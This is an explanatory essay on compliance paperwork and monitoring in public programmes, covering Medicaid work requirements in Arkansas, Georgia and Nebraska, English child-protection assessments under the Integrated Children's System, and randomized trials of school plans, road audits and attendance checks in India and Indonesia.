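Sommers and colleagues interviewed 3,004 low-income adults by telephone in late 2018 and compared them with 2,951 they had surveyed two years earlier. The comparison groups were Arkansans too young or too old for the rule, and adults in Kentucky, Louisiana and Texas, where no such rule was in force. The table shows the percentage of each group with Medicaid or a plan from the government-run insurance marketplace. The researchers combined the two because Arkansas used marketplace plans for Medicaid enrollees.

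| Group | 2016 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas, aged 30–49 | 70.5 | 63.7 | −6.8 |
| Arkansas, other ages | 51.8 | 55.7 | +3.9 |
| Other states, aged 30–49 | 59.0 | 60.4 | +1.4 |
| Other states, other ages | 46.2 | 44.9 | −1.3 |

In Arkansas, the target age group did 10.7 points worse than other ages, while in the other states it did 2.7 points better. The difference between those gaps, 13.4 points, is an estimate of the rule's effect that excludes trends affecting all Arkansans or everyone in that age group. After adjusting for education, sex and other characteristics, the researchers estimated the fall in coverage at 13.2 points (95 per cent confidence interval 3.2 to 23.3). The share with no insurance rose by 7.1 points (0.5 to 13.6).

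These intervals are wide, and only 14 per cent of the people contacted completed the 2018 survey. But the state's own count of removals implies a fall of about 12 points. Gangopadhyaya and Karpman (2025), in *The Impact of Arkansas Medicaid Work Requirements on Coverage and Employment*, reached a similar conclusion from a much larger government survey. They compared Arkansans aged 30 to 49 who were probably not exempt with similar people in other states that had expanded Medicaid. The rule was associated with a 4.4-point rise in the share without insurance, and a 7.4-point rise among people below the poverty line. Age groups outside the rule and people who were probably exempt showed no such rise, so something else in Arkansas is unlikely to have caused the losses.

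In March 2019 a federal judge stopped the programme, ruling that it did not serve Medicaid's central purpose of providing medical coverage. By then about 18,000 people had lost their insurance. *Medicaid Work Requirements In Arkansas*, a follow-up survey by Sommers, Chen and colleagues, found that most of the coverage losses had reversed by late 2019. Of 117 respondents in the target age group who had lost coverage in the previous year, half had serious trouble paying medical debts, 56 per cent had delayed care because of the cost and 64 per cent had delayed taking medicines. These rates were significantly higher than among people who had stayed insured, though some of the 117 must have lost coverage for other reasons.

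### Why the employment result is weaker

Neither group of researchers found an increase in employment. The estimated change was −1.1 percentage points in the first survey, with a confidence interval from −8.7 to 6.5, and −0.7 points in Gangopadhyaya and Karpman's data. Neither estimate was close to statistically significant. The Arkansas evidence cannot prove that work requirements in general fail to get people into jobs, though opponents often cite it as proof.

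Nearly 97 per cent of the target group in the survey already met the requirement or should have been exempt before it began. If every one of the remaining 3.3 per cent had found a job because of the rule, employment would have risen by 3.3 percentage points. That is well inside the interval, so the survey could easily have missed the effect even if the rule had succeeded completely. Sommers and colleagues acknowledge that there was "little margin" for improvement and that they cannot rule out changes large enough to matter. Gangopadhyaya and Karpman's result is somewhat more informative because they looked at people who were probably not exempt, though many of them already had jobs too.

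The programme was also short. Federal and state officials said that researchers should have followed people for longer. The follow-up survey covered 18 months, but the rule was not in force for about nine of them, so the survey could not measure the effect of a permanent requirement. A longer programme would have had more time both to change people's behaviour and to remove them from Medicaid.

Only 1,452 of the 18,000 had reapplied, which Alex Azar, then the US health secretary, took as a fairly strong sign that the others had found jobs and insurance elsewhere. But people who lost coverage in 2018 could not reapply until January 2019, and many didn't know the rules. Of the 117 people in the follow-up by Sommers and colleagues, 56 per cent were back on Medicaid or a marketplace plan, 26 per cent were uninsured and only 8 per cent had insurance through an employer.

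### Wrongful failure and diverted effort

The main problem in Arkansas was that people lost Medicaid even though they met the work rule or should have been exempt. The Los Angeles Times put the target population at 100,000, and in the 2018 survey 3.9 per cent of the target group did not meet the rule, which would be roughly 3,900 people. Even if the state had removed all of them, roughly 14,000 of the 18,000 people it removed would have lost coverage wrongly.

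That figure relies on what people told interviewers, and they may have exaggerated how much they worked. The survey also counted anyone actively looking for work as compliant, whereas the state credited at most 39 hours of job search a month. If the true rate of non-compliance was three times the survey's estimate, the minimum number of wrongful removals falls to about 6,000. Some of these people may have had other insurance and let their Medicaid lapse.

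Wrongful failure differs from the diverted effort in the Dutch job-search trial, where claimants seem to have neglected their personal contacts in favour of applications that a caseworker could check. The house cleaner did her work without cutting back to file reports, but she produced too little evidence of it. Most of the people who lost coverage in Arkansas never filed a report, so they can't have spent much time on reporting. Making reports quicker to file would therefore have freed few hours for work, but it might have kept many people insured.

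Most of the effort that went into checking was the government's. Setting up the Arkansas programme cost an estimated $26 million, with no new money for job training. Yet in the follow-up survey, 28 per cent of the 106 people who were not meeting the requirement said they would like to start work if a job were available. Of those who wanted to work, 81 per cent said training or education would help them find a job, and 72 per cent said transport would.

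### The case for work requirements

Supporters make a moral argument as well as an economic one. In Axios' *Medicaid work rules coming nationwide, echoing Arkansas rollout* (2025), Arkansas's governor, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, says that able-bodied adults who receive free health care from taxpayers should work, study, volunteer or look after their children. On this view, the requirement is fair even if it never raises employment. Seema Verma, who ran the federal Medicaid agency, CMS, in 2018, said the aim was to give people "the right incentives to live healthier, independent lives". The Paragon Health Institute, a think tank that supports the policy, argues that the link between insurance and health is weak and that many studies associate work with better health. But healthier people also find it easier to work, so that association does not show how much a work requirement would improve health.

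Older welfare-to-work schemes provide some evidence that work requirements can raise employment, though the gains were modest and short-lived. The federal health department uses these schemes to estimate that a national Medicaid requirement could lift 1.6 to 2.9 million people out of poverty. AcademyHealth's *A Decisionmaker’s Guide to Competing Health Evidence* (2026) points out that the older schemes also provided childcare, transport and training, and that the estimate assumes people comply and leaves out losses caused by paperwork.

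Supporters also respond to the Arkansas findings by pointing out that if a state can confirm from wage records that someone works, that person never has to file a report. CMS (2026) is promoting automation and real-time verification, and has $200 million in grants to help states build the systems. These systems would replace reports made for inspection with payroll records, which employers already keep for other reasons.

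The reply is sound but incomplete, because Arkansas was already matching data in 2018. The people who lost coverage were among those whom the records could not clear, about 70 per cent of whom did not report. If matching clears two-thirds of 100,000 people and 70 per cent of the rest don't report, about 23,000 have nothing on file. Clearing three-quarters would reduce that number to 17,500, and clearing nine-tenths would reduce it to 7,000. Better matching therefore helps a great deal, and a larger share of the people left over really don't comply. But they will still include house cleaners paid in cash, students whose colleges don't share records with the state, and people whose illness has not yet produced a medical bill.

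A better reporting system can help some people. Michigan designed its letters and website around the people who would use them, and the trained helpers interviewed for *Health Navigator Perspectives on Implementation of Healthy Michigan Plan Work Requirements* thought they were an improvement. The helpers still found the policy hard to navigate and expected many people to lose coverage. Michigan's requirement ended before the state removed anyone, so nobody knows whether the helpers were right.

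### Georgia's Pathways programme

Georgia opened Pathways to Coverage in July 2023. It offers Medicaid to low-income adults who did not previously qualify, if they show 80 hours a month of work or similar activity. Supporters often cite it as a model. The state expected 25,000 people to enrol in the first year, but AcademyHealth cites early reports of about 7,500, and the state's tracker showed about 16,800 in April 2026.

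The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that Georgia spent $54.2 million on administration in the programme's first four and a half years, more than twice the $26.1 million it spent on medical care. Most of the administrative money went on rebuilding the state's eligibility and enrolment system, and the federal government paid about 88 per cent of it.

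The ratio exaggerates the running cost of checking hours. The four and a half years began well before anyone could enrol, a new computer system can serve people for years, and medical spending was low because few people had joined. Low enrolment is itself a concern, but Georgia has no comparison group to show how many people the work rule kept out and how many hadn't heard of the new programme. The people who enrolled gained insurance they would not otherwise have had. Georgia's figures show that automated verification can be expensive to build, and that building it doesn't guarantee that eligible people will manage to enrol.

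### The national requirement

A law that President Trump signed in 2025 extends work requirements to most of the country. Adults aged 19 to 64 in the expanded part of Medicaid must show 80 hours a month of work, study or community service, or an income of $580 a month, the pay for 80 hours at the federal minimum wage. Parents of children aged 13 or under, people who are "medically frail" and several other groups are exempt. States must check existing data first. If they can't confirm that someone qualifies, the person has 30 days to send proof, according to PBS's *As states face stricter Medicaid work requirements, Nebraska is an early test*.

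CMS expects about 15 per cent of enrollees in this group to lose coverage. It attributes roughly nine of those 15 points to people who don't meet the requirement and six to paperwork and other administrative barriers. CMS therefore expects about two in five of the losses to be wrongful or at least procedural. DeMillo (2026) reports in *Arkansas’ new work requirements come at a hard moment* that state officials began testing their data checks in July 2026 and still estimate that as many as 42,000 people will lose coverage, more than twice as many as in 2018. The new rule covers a wider range of ages, so the two numbers are not directly comparable.

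States have had to build their systems quickly and still lack some of the data they need. In October 2026, Louisiana still didn't know how to verify who was enrolled in school, and Missouri had no automatic way to identify people too ill to work, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *States Not Ready for Medicaid Work Requirements* (2026). Federal rules let states take a person's word about illness for the first year, but Fortune's *Trump's new Medicaid rules will kick in, and GOP states are tougher* (2026) reports that at least six states want documents immediately. To get those documents, an uninsured applicant may need to see a doctor they may not be able to afford without Medicaid.

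The original deadline for every affected state was 1 January 2027. On 13 November 2026, the administration offered to let states wait until July 2027 to start removing people. Galewitz (2026) reports in *It's the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid* that states have until 11 December to decide whether to go ahead in January anyway.

Nebraska started early, in May 2026 for new applicants and in July for people already enrolled. Michigan Public (2026) reports that state officials say they can use data to confirm compliance for about three-quarters of the people subject to the rule. By the end of August, the state had denied 557 applications and ended coverage for 533 people because of the requirement, according to Nebraska Appleseed's *Medicaid Expansion Work Requirements*. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting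 Requirement* (2026) found that 92 per cent of those who lost coverage at renewal had not provided information the state asked for. Data matching seems to have worked well for many others. Of the 2,449 people who kept coverage because of work or another qualifying activity, 97 per cent met the income threshold, which a state can often check without asking for documents.

The 92 per cent doesn't show how many people were wrongly failed, because some who didn't reply may have had no job and no exemption, and others may have moved away or found other insurance. Missing paperwork was also common before the rule, when it accounted for 53 per cent of people who lost Medicaid in the state, according to KFF's *A Closer Look at Nebraska*. The denials also exclude another 4,434 applicants whom the state turned away for "any other reason", a category it has not explained. Nebraska could identify some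 of the people it wrongly removed by checking wage records that employers file later. Anyone who was earning $580 a month had met the requirement.

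## Record-keeping and inspection in English child protection

Arkansas could confirm many people's working hours from existing records, but English councils have no record that shows whether a child is safe at home, so they send a social worker to find out. A case starts when a teacher, neighbour, relative or police officer reports a worry about a child, which the council calls a referral. The social worker visits the family, talks to the child and the parents, asks schools and health staff what they know, and judges whether the family needs help. If the danger is serious, the council can ask a court to remove the child.

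Abuse usually happens in private and its signs are ambiguous, since a bruise can come from a fall or a blow. A social worker who establishes what happened still has to predict what the parents will do next.

### Why each death brought new rules

The public rarely hears about child protection work until a child dies. In 2010 the government asked Eileen Munro, a professor at the London School of Economics, to review the system. *The Munro Review of Child Protection Part One* (2010) traces the pattern of public outcry followed by reform to the killing of Maria Colwell in 1973. Before then, there was no public outcry against professionals when parents killed a child. The inquiry into Maria's death led to new local review committees, and the inquiry into Victoria Climbié's death, published in 2003, contributed to new local safeguarding boards. After 17-month-old Peter Connelly died in the London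 borough of Haringey in 2007, the government ordered another round of reviews. The national guidance on how agencies should work together grew from seven pages in 1974 to 390 in 2010, when it also referred readers to another 424 pages.

*The Munro Review of Child Protection: Final Report* (Munro, 2011) explains why the rules kept growing. Once people know that a child died, the warning signs look obvious, so inquiries tend to conclude that somebody made a mistake. The usual remedies are to tell staff to try harder, write more procedures and check more closely that staff follow them. Each new rule makes sense by itself, but together the rules leave staff with less time and attention for children.

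Child deaths also bring more work. After the publicity about Peter Connelly's death, referrals rose by 11 per cent in a year, to about 607,000 in 2009/10. Only about 6 per cent of these referrals led to a formal child protection plan or concerned a child who already had one.

### The Integrated Children's System

The government built its rules for handling referrals into the Integrated Children's System (ICS), a national design for the software that councils used to manage cases. Each stage had a form and a deadline:

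- Within one working day of a referral, the council decided what to do about it.
- Within seven working days, extended to ten in 2010, a social worker completed an initial assessment, which included seeing the child.
- Within 35 working days, a social worker completed a more detailed core assessment if the case needed one.

The deadlines addressed managers' reasonable worry about "drift", in which a case sits untouched while a child remains in danger. A family court judge told Munro that a two-month delay takes up about 1 per cent of a childhood.

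Deadlines are also easy to count, and the government made the time taken to finish an assessment a national performance indicator. Inspectors judged councils partly on whether they had followed the process. In 2009, the directors of children's services complained that inspectors' grade descriptions largely measured conformity to process. Munro concluded that the indicator and the inspections together led councils to focus too much on the deadline and too little on the quality of the assessment.

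In one council, on-screen traffic lights showed social workers how much time was left for each assessment. In another, senior managers planned to print weekly graphs of performance against the targets, with tables exposing individual failures. The initial assessment form was typically ten pages long and had more than twenty free-text boxes on subjects such as the child's "self-care skills" and the family's "social integration". Social workers had to fill in a separate form for each child in a family.

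### How social workers met the deadlines

Researchers began observing this system in 2007. They studied 15 assessment teams in five local authorities, including a London borough, an English county and a rural area of Wales. They spent about 240 days observing and analysing everyday practice, held 60 interviews and 10 focus groups, and read case files (Wastell, White and Broadhurst, *The Chiasmus of Design*). In *Performing 'Initial Assessment'*, Broadhurst, Wastell and colleagues (2010) argued that formal procedures and the software that enforced them may have made children less safe. In *When policy o'erleaps itself*, White, Wastell and colleagues (2010) drew on two years of observation to argue that the attempt to micro-manage social work through the ICS had disrupted it.

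In all but one of the authorities, teams received far more referrals than they could handle, and they found ways to close cases early. One team leader with 50 new contacts to clear by the end of the day said, "we are looking to close cases not open them". Some teams sent referrals back and asked for more information. Staff routinely treated anonymous callers as malicious, although a family friend who wanted to stay anonymous had twice reported concerns about Victoria Climbié. The researchers heard that teams routinely took no action over children older than 13, reasoning that these children must have coped with their circumstances for years. When police reported domestic violence in a family, one office answered the first two reports with a letter and visited only after the third.

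Deadlines distorted judgement. A social worker who decided that a case needed no further action no longer had to deal with the case or its deadline, while one who waited for a health visitor to ring back risked missing the target. One manager asked why an assessment was unfinished and argued that the health visitor's answer would not change the outcome. The social worker refused to sign without that answer.

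Social workers also inflated evidence. One question on the form was whether the child had been seen. A new manager pointed out that the question did not specify by whom, so a social worker could answer "yes" if a teacher had seen the child. In all five authorities, staff filled in the front and back of the form but left out the middle, which was about the child. They copied text between siblings' records, and busy teams asked students to write up cases they knew nothing about.

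One workaround probably protected children. Some teams marked an assessment as complete to meet the target but kept the case open for "review" while they gathered more information. The record was false, but the family got more attention than the deadline allowed. Stopping the false entries without changing the deadline could have made those children less safe.

### What watching the teams can show about harm

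The observations are good evidence that staff took shortcuts, because the researchers watched them work, read the resulting files and heard them explain their reasons. They are weaker evidence that the deadlines caused the shortcuts, since all five authorities worked to similar national rules and there was no comparison group without deadlines. Teams with fewer referrals and more staff relied much less on risky shortcuts, which suggests that overwork caused much of the problem. A team with more referrals than it can handle has to turn some families away even without deadlines.

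The researchers found their closest evidence of harm in the files of open cases, which commonly showed a series of initial assessments, each more serious than the last, before a child received a full service. Some of those children probably needed help sooner. But the open files leave out children whose cases were closed and who never came back, whether they were safe or suffering unnoticed. Wastell and colleagues do not estimate how many children were harmed and write only of conditions that make errors more likely. They describe their tone as deliberately polemical.

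Preventable deaths are also too rare to show whether shortcuts put children at greater risk. If a council received 3,600 referrals a year and one in 10,000 ended in a death it could have prevented, it would have no such death in about seven years out of ten. If shortcuts doubled the risk, it would still have none in about half of all years. Munro left preventable deaths out of the figures she proposed for comparing councils because there are so few. A better test would have been to assign deadlines to some councils at random and track what happened to the children, much as researchers later did with school inspections in Madhya Pradesh.

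### Munro's diagnosis

Munro accepted much of the ethnographers' account and explained how the situation it described had arisen. She wrote that the system concentrated on "doing things right" (following procedures) when it should have concentrated on "doing the right thing" (checking whether children were being helped). She compared the first approach to a thermostat, which keeps a room at the chosen temperature whether or not that temperature is right. Similarly, a council that checks only whether its assessments are on time will not discover that the deadline is a poor measure of help.

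She explains this focus with Power's account of the audit society. Auditors once listened to people describe how they had done their work. To save time and money, they switched to checking an organisation's internal controls, and written records became more important.

Munro also describes two vicious circles. Social workers who have little freedom to use their judgement get less satisfaction from the job, and more of them go off sick or leave. Their colleagues take over their cases, have less time for each family and become dissatisfied in turn. This is plausible, but the accompanying diagram shows only the direction of each effect, not its size.

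Munro met 250 children and young people and received more than 450 submissions for her review's first report. A survey by the magazine Community Care, which the Childhood Wellbeing Research Centre analysed for the review, drew around 550 responses. People unhappy with the system may have been more likely to respond. The review also does not independently confirm the ethnographies, because Sue White, one of the ethnographers, sat on Munro's expert reference group, and she and David Wastell both advised the review on computer systems.

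### How much time records take

In her analysis of the effects of prescription, Munro says the ICS took up "large amounts of time" but gives no figure. When councils piloted the system, Shaw, Bell and colleagues examined how social workers used their time as part of an evaluation of four sites. They found substantial problems in putting the government's plans into practice (*An exemplary scheme?*, 2009).

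*Case Recording In Child Protection*, a more recent review of research, reports that administration takes up from about a quarter of a social worker's time to between 60 and 80 per cent. The figures come from Holmes and McDermid (2013) and the British Association of Social Workers (2020). In a 37-hour week, that is 9 to 30 hours. Case records are only part of this administration, and the studies are hard to compare. Self-reports may also be too low, since practitioners often underestimate how long these tasks take.

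Research for the Department for Education, published in 2021, found that front-line social workers spent less than a third of their time with families. The government-commissioned care review led by Josh MacAlister relied on this figure, according to Community Care's *End ‘staggering misuse’ of children’s social workers to allow more direct work* (2022). Record-keeping takes up only part of the remaining time. Social workers also travel, attend court, discuss cases with supervisors and ring schools, and some of this helps children as much as a visit does.

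These surveys show that the demands took a lot of social workers' time, but they cannot show how much of it was wasted. Working that out would require knowing what social workers did when the demands eased.

### What happened when the deadlines were relaxed

Eileen Munro recommended abolishing the fixed deadlines and the split between initial and core assessments. Between March and September 2011, the government allowed eight councils to try more flexible rules. Emily Munro (no relation) and Lushey evaluated the trials in *The impact of more flexible assessment practices* (2012). They read documents from all eight councils, and interviewed 40 professionals and examined 22 case records in three of them.

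One of the three supplied figures from before and during its trial.

| One council's figures | Before | During |
|---|---|---|
| Children seen within five days of referral | 74% | 40% |
| Families visited three or more times during the assessment | 35% | 72% |
| Average time to complete an assessment | 44 days | 43 days |
| Assessments completed within 50 days | 96% | 79% |
| Average time a case stayed open | 70 days | 73 days |

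Without the deadline, social workers visited families more often before reaching a conclusion, but they took longer to make the first visit. They still saw children within 24 hours when investigating suspected serious harm. For most other children, the deadline had meant a visit within days. The total number of visits over the life of a case stayed about the same, so the extra early visits mostly replaced visits in the later planning stage.

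Social workers said they could now arrange visits around a family's routine. One recalled that before the trial they had told parents to keep children home from football so that an assessment could be finished on time. The extra time helped particularly in domestic violence cases, where a social worker may need to see the mother alone and find out whether her partner is monitoring her calls.

But some less urgent cases that social workers would once have closed quickly stayed open because nobody had a reason to write them up. Families waited to hear that the council would take no action. One manager noted that an open case was a good defence against being given another. Staff in one busy team used the flexibility to cope with too much work, as one would expect from Wastell and colleagues' observations.

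Relaxing the rules did not clearly reduce paperwork either. Some social workers spent less time on records, while others collected more information and had to write it up. The evaluators rated 13 of the 22 assessments as good, but they had no earlier assessments to compare them with, so they could not tell whether quality had improved.

Six of the eight councils set a maximum of 35 or 45 working days even though they were free to drop the limit, and most of the staff interviewed welcomed having one. The revised national guidance of 2013 replaced the two assessments with one and also set a maximum of 45 working days.

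Community Care reports that Islington's trial teams had to visit the child within ten days but no longer had to complete an assessment by then, and a manager reviewed progress at 45 days. A deadline for the visit gets the child seen promptly without forcing the social worker to reach a conclusion after one conversation.

### Why social workers need records

Some of the time spent on records protects children directly. Five bruises or missed appointments in a year may be a serious sign even though each may mean little alone, and often no one person has seen all five. Social workers also leave, and their replacements need to know what they learned. The inquiry into Victoria Climbié's death found serious failures in recording and passing on information, and recommended that every child's file contain a properly kept chronology. Munro, though critical of bureaucracy, wrote that the importance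 of recording to child protection "cannot be over-estimated".

Wastell and colleagues observed one team manager who read the original referral beside each new assessment to check whether the social worker had covered the family's history and noticed repeated concerns. That check works only if the file contains a coherent account of the family, which the ICS forms made difficult to write. The researchers examined 65 children's records in one authority and struggled to form a picture of any child from the information scattered across the boxes. A social worker could therefore meet the deadline with a form that was almost useless to the next social worker.

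The trial councils designed simpler forms with fewer boxes, and most social workers preferred them. Emily Munro and Lushey also found the new assessments easier to follow, although a few staff worried that without prompts they might miss something. Hackney, in east London, kept the records but organised social workers into small units, each with a coordinator who entered all the data. An evaluation found that staff spent more time with families and that sickness fell by 55 per cent. Hackney also changed its recruitment, training and management, so these improvements can't all be attributed to the coordinators.

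### Inspection and AI note-taking since the review

Munro later told Community Care, in *Eileen Munro on the legacy of her child protection review*, that the system she had envisaged had not come about, largely because of public spending cuts. She said she had also underestimated how hard councils would find it to move away from compliance while still mindful of the government and Ofsted, the inspectorate. MacAlister's 2022 review identified similar causes: too many national requirements, time spent preparing for inspection, poor computer systems and fear of taking risks.

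Inspection has moved in the direction she wanted. Under the framework Ofsted has used since 2018, inspectors grade councils on children's experiences and progress and on the effect of the council's leaders. They discuss cases with social workers as well as reading the files. These changes make a form completed on time but with little in it less useful to a council. But inspectors still learn much of what they know about a child from the record, so a council has reason to make its records look good.

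Since 2024, English councils have also been trying AI tools, such as Magic Notes, that record a conversation with a family and draft the case note, which reduces the time social workers spend on records. If a tool cuts a social worker's weekly recording from 20 hours to 12, it frees eight hours, minus the time spent checking the drafts. Without that checking, a misheard or invented remark about a parent could stay on a family's file for years. Whether children benefit also depends on what managers do with the saved hours, which they might leave for visits or fill with more cases or longer notes.

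The ICS is a reason for caution here. Munro warned that new technology usually changes a task rather than just speeding it up, sometimes in unexpected ways. If software fills in a ten-page form in a minute, social workers lose their main reason to complain about its length, even if nobody reads the middle pages. Councils could check which parts of a record their staff open to see which ones they use. But they should be slow to delete the rest, because a note that nobody has opened for years may matter when a child is referred again.

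## School improvement plans in Madhya Pradesh

The government of the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh wanted to improve schools by assessing them and having them write improvement plans. It agreed to introduce the programme in schools chosen at random. This allowed a better test of whether required paperwork serves its goal than the study of English social workers, which had no comparison group.

In 2016 only 31 per cent of fifth-grade pupils in the state's government schools could read a second-grade text, and 15 per cent could do division. Pupil attendance, measured on unannounced visits, had fallen from 68 to 55 per cent in six years. The state had more than 110,000 public schools, far too many for senior officials to visit.

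### What the programme asked for

The government developed the programme, called Shaala Gunwatta, with Ark, a London education charity that Britain's aid department had hired to help. Ark spent two school years adapting it in 100 schools.

Assessors first rated each school's strengths and weaknesses. Inspectors, staff and parents' representatives then helped draw up a plan with specific steps for that school. Local supervisors were supposed to return regularly to check progress and give advice. The assessments and progress reports went online, where senior officials could read them.

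Nobody's pay or job depended on the ratings. The designers wanted teachers and administrators to cooperate, so they presented the programme as a shared effort to keep improving rather than a way to hold anyone to account.

### What changed in the schools

Muralidharan and Singh (2020), in *Improving Public Sector Management at Scale?*, evaluated the programme as it expanded between 2014 and 2016. They randomly assigned 1,774 of 11,235 elementary schools in five districts to receive it. They did this by cluster, each with about 40 schools under the same supervisors, so that a supervisor's schools were either all in the programme or all outside it. They ran their own tests in 100 programme schools and 202 comparison schools, and used official test results as well. They also recorded absences, observed lessons, and surveyed principals, teachers and pupils.

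Assessors completed their work in 93 per cent of the programme schools and the improvement plans appeared on the website, but almost nothing else changed. Supervisors visited programme schools no more often than other schools, and their inspections were no different. School management committees, through which parents can put pressure on a school, were no more active. A third of teachers and nearly half of pupils were absent, with no difference between programme schools and the others. Programme teachers did not spend more time teaching, use textbooks more or check homework more often.

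Pupils learned no more than they would have without the programme, either three to four months or 15 to 18 months after it began. The trial was precise enough to rule out gains as small as 0.1 to 0.15 standard deviations, which makes it much better evidence of no effect than the small Dutch job-search trial. A gain of 0.15 standard deviations would move a pupil from the middle of the range past about six in every hundred pupils.

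### Explanations for the failure

The assessors rated 91 per cent of schools below the standard, which suggests that few assessors were colluding with staff to inflate the ratings. The ratings also helped predict pupils' later achievement and teachers' absence, even after Muralidharan and Singh accounted for past achievement.

Teachers could have acted on that information without any pressure from above, but the classroom observations showed no sign that they did. The programme also doesn't seem to have failed for lack of time. Muralidharan and Singh studied its expansion to about 25,000 schools as well, by which time its designers had been refining it for more than five years. They matched schools that joined with similar schools that didn't, and again found no effect on learning. This comparison was not randomised, but test scores in the two groups had followed similar trends in earlier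 years.

Interviews with teachers, principals and supervisors suggest that the programme had become an exercise in submitting forms on time. Staff thought of it mainly as a way to collect data, and it effectively ended for each school once the school had filed its plan.

Muralidharan and Singh suspect that the underlying problem was incentives. Officials and teachers had little to gain from better learning, and the programme didn't change that. The trial could not test this explanation, because no group of schools received the same assessments with rewards or penalties attached, so the support comes from other studies. School ratings in the United States and Britain have raised pupils' performance when weak schools faced sanctions. In another experiment they cite, grants to schools had no effect alone but helped when combined with incentives for teachers. They accept that other kinds of support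 might have made the Indian programme work without formal incentives. A commentary from the RISE Programme, which published their paper, puts more of the blame on conflict between the programme's instructions to schools and the demands they faced from the rest of the system.

### How the paper trail looked like success

Senior officials could see that assessors had visited and that plans were online, so by those measures the programme was working. When Muralidharan and Singh presented their results, the government had already planned to expand the programme to 25,000 schools in late 2016. A similar national programme has since reached more than 600,000 of a planned 1.6 million schools.

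The records probably explain only part of the expansion. The state had planned from the start to expand the programme in stages, and Muralidharan and Singh write only that the perception of success "may have contributed" to the national expansion. They also point to bureaucracies' habit of copying more admired organisations. More than 84 countries have tried some form of school management reform, so adopting one looked like good practice whether or not it worked. But officials would have had a reason to hesitate if they had been watching attendance or test scores instead of uploads.

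The schools had plans and carried on as before, which is decoupling in its original form. It is less clearly goal displacement, because staff had more paperwork but teaching and learning were no worse than in the comparison schools. The trial is therefore evidence of wasted effort, not of harm to pupils. The larger problem may be that the state put less effort into finding a reform that would work, though nobody has measured that.

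### Auditing village roads in Indonesia

In 2003, 608 villages in East and Central Java were each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A national programme typically gave each village about $8,800 for the work, and a village team bought the materials and hired the workers. A dishonest team could charge for rocks that never arrived, or bill for work that villagers had done for free.

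*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) tested whether government audits would reduce the theft. A village normally had about a 4 per cent chance of an audit. In randomly chosen subdistricts, villages learned before construction began that an audit was certain. The auditors would check the accounts, inspect the road and read their findings aloud at an open village meeting.

Olken measured theft separately from the audits, both in villages that were certain to be audited and in those that were not. Engineers dug ten holes, each 40 centimetres square, at random points in each finished road to estimate how much material the team had used. Surveyors collected local prices and asked workers about their pay. Olken then compared the estimated cost of the road with what the village said it had spent. Some sand blows off a truck even without theft, so the researchers also built four short test roads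 to measure normal losses.

About 28 per cent of reported spending on the road was missing in villages that were not certain to be audited, compared with 19 per cent in villages that were. Most of Olken's estimates of the reduction are between 7.6 and 9.1 percentage points, depending on the method and on whether they include extras such as culverts. One is only 4.8 points and not statistically significant. The reduction apparently came from higher actual spending and not from lower reported spending, which suggests that the villages did more than improve their bookkeeping, although this breakdown is too imprecise to be sure. In an earlier version of the paper, Olken calculated that the audits were worth what they cost.

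The auditors reported a problem in 90 per cent of villages, but usually a procedural one. Half the villages had not kept the daily expenditure ledger properly, and 38 per cent had not followed the rules for buying materials. Findings like these rarely prove theft, which may help explain why almost a fifth of the money was still missing. Still, when auditors scored a village's administration one standard deviation better, its missing spending was about 5.5 percentage points lower. Receipts for rocks referred to rocks that should have been in the road, which the auditors also inspected.

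Prosecutions of village officials were rare, but a bad report could embarrass them and make a village head lose the next election. Among villages facing an audit, missing spending fell to about 6 per cent where the head was up for re-election within two years.

The auditors did not check who got jobs on the project. Relatives of village officials were 8 percentage points more likely to report paid work on the road in audited villages than in unaudited ones. For relatives of the project's head, the difference was 14 points. These effects are large, since only 30 per cent of surveyed households had anyone working on the road for pay. Olken thinks some officials may have started favouring their families when stealing became riskier, but they could also have hired relatives because they trusted them to work hard. The audits reduced theft either way, but some of the benefit may have gone to officials'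 families instead of the village.

Olken also tried to get residents to do more of the checking in about two-thirds of the villages, which were chosen at random regardless of whether they were certain to be audited. Hundreds of invitations raised attendance by about 40 per cent at the meetings where project leaders had to account for the money. The invitations reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points but had no effect on missing materials, and materials made up most of the cost. Workers had a personal reason to fight for their wages, but everyone could leave it to someone else to ask about the materials. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in a paper also called *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed the experiment and found that encouraging villagers to take part reduced missing spending overall in villages without an audit. The effect disappeared in villages with an audit, perhaps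 because villagers who expect the government to check see less need to do it themselves.

### Photographing teachers

Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2012), in *Incentives Work*, tested a simpler kind of monitoring in 120 informal schools in rural India. Each school had one teacher, so a teacher's absence generally meant no lessons. According to *Monitoring Works*, an earlier paper on the trial, teachers in a random half of the schools received a camera with a date and time function they could not alter. A child photographed the teacher and the other pupils at the start and end of each day.

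The photographs determined teachers' pay. Teachers who came for 20 days in a month earned 1,000 rupees. They gained 50 rupees for each extra day and lost 50 for each day they missed, but never earned less than 500.

Teacher absence fell by 21 percentage points relative to the other schools, and pupils' test scores rose by 0.17 standard deviations. The Madhya Pradesh trial could have detected a gain in scores of that size. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the pupils and tests were different, but using a camera for a few seconds each day led to a measurable gain in scores, while a full assessment and a written plan did not.

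The cameras and the new pay rule arrived together, so comparing schools cannot show the effect of the cameras alone. Duflo and colleagues examined this with a model of teachers' decisions and concluded that teachers responded strongly to the money.

### When exemptions replaced penalties

Government nurses in the state of Rajasthan were also often absent. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) studied an attempt to get them to come to work. A local charity recorded whether the nurses were at their health centres, and the government promised to punish those with the worst attendance.

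At first the monitoring worked very well. But after a few months the local health administration began to let nurses claim more and more "exempt days", on which absences did not count against them. Within about a year and a half, the programme no longer had any effect.

An administrator could excuse an absence without falsifying the attendance record. Some exemptions may have been reasonable, since nurses have duties outside the health centre, and the reasonable ones would have made the others harder to refuse.

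### Evidence, faking and consequences

| Programme | What the overseer checked | What could happen to the person checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| School plans, Madhya Pradesh | Completed assessments and uploaded plans | Nothing | No change in teaching or learning |
| Road audits, Java | Accounts and the finished road | Public embarrassment, lost votes, rarely prosecution | Missing spending down about 8 points |
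| Cameras, rural India | Dated photographs of the teacher in class | Lower pay | Absence down 21 points, test scores up |
| Nurse monitoring, Rajasthan | Presence at the health centre | Penalties, until exemptions spread | Large early gain, then none |

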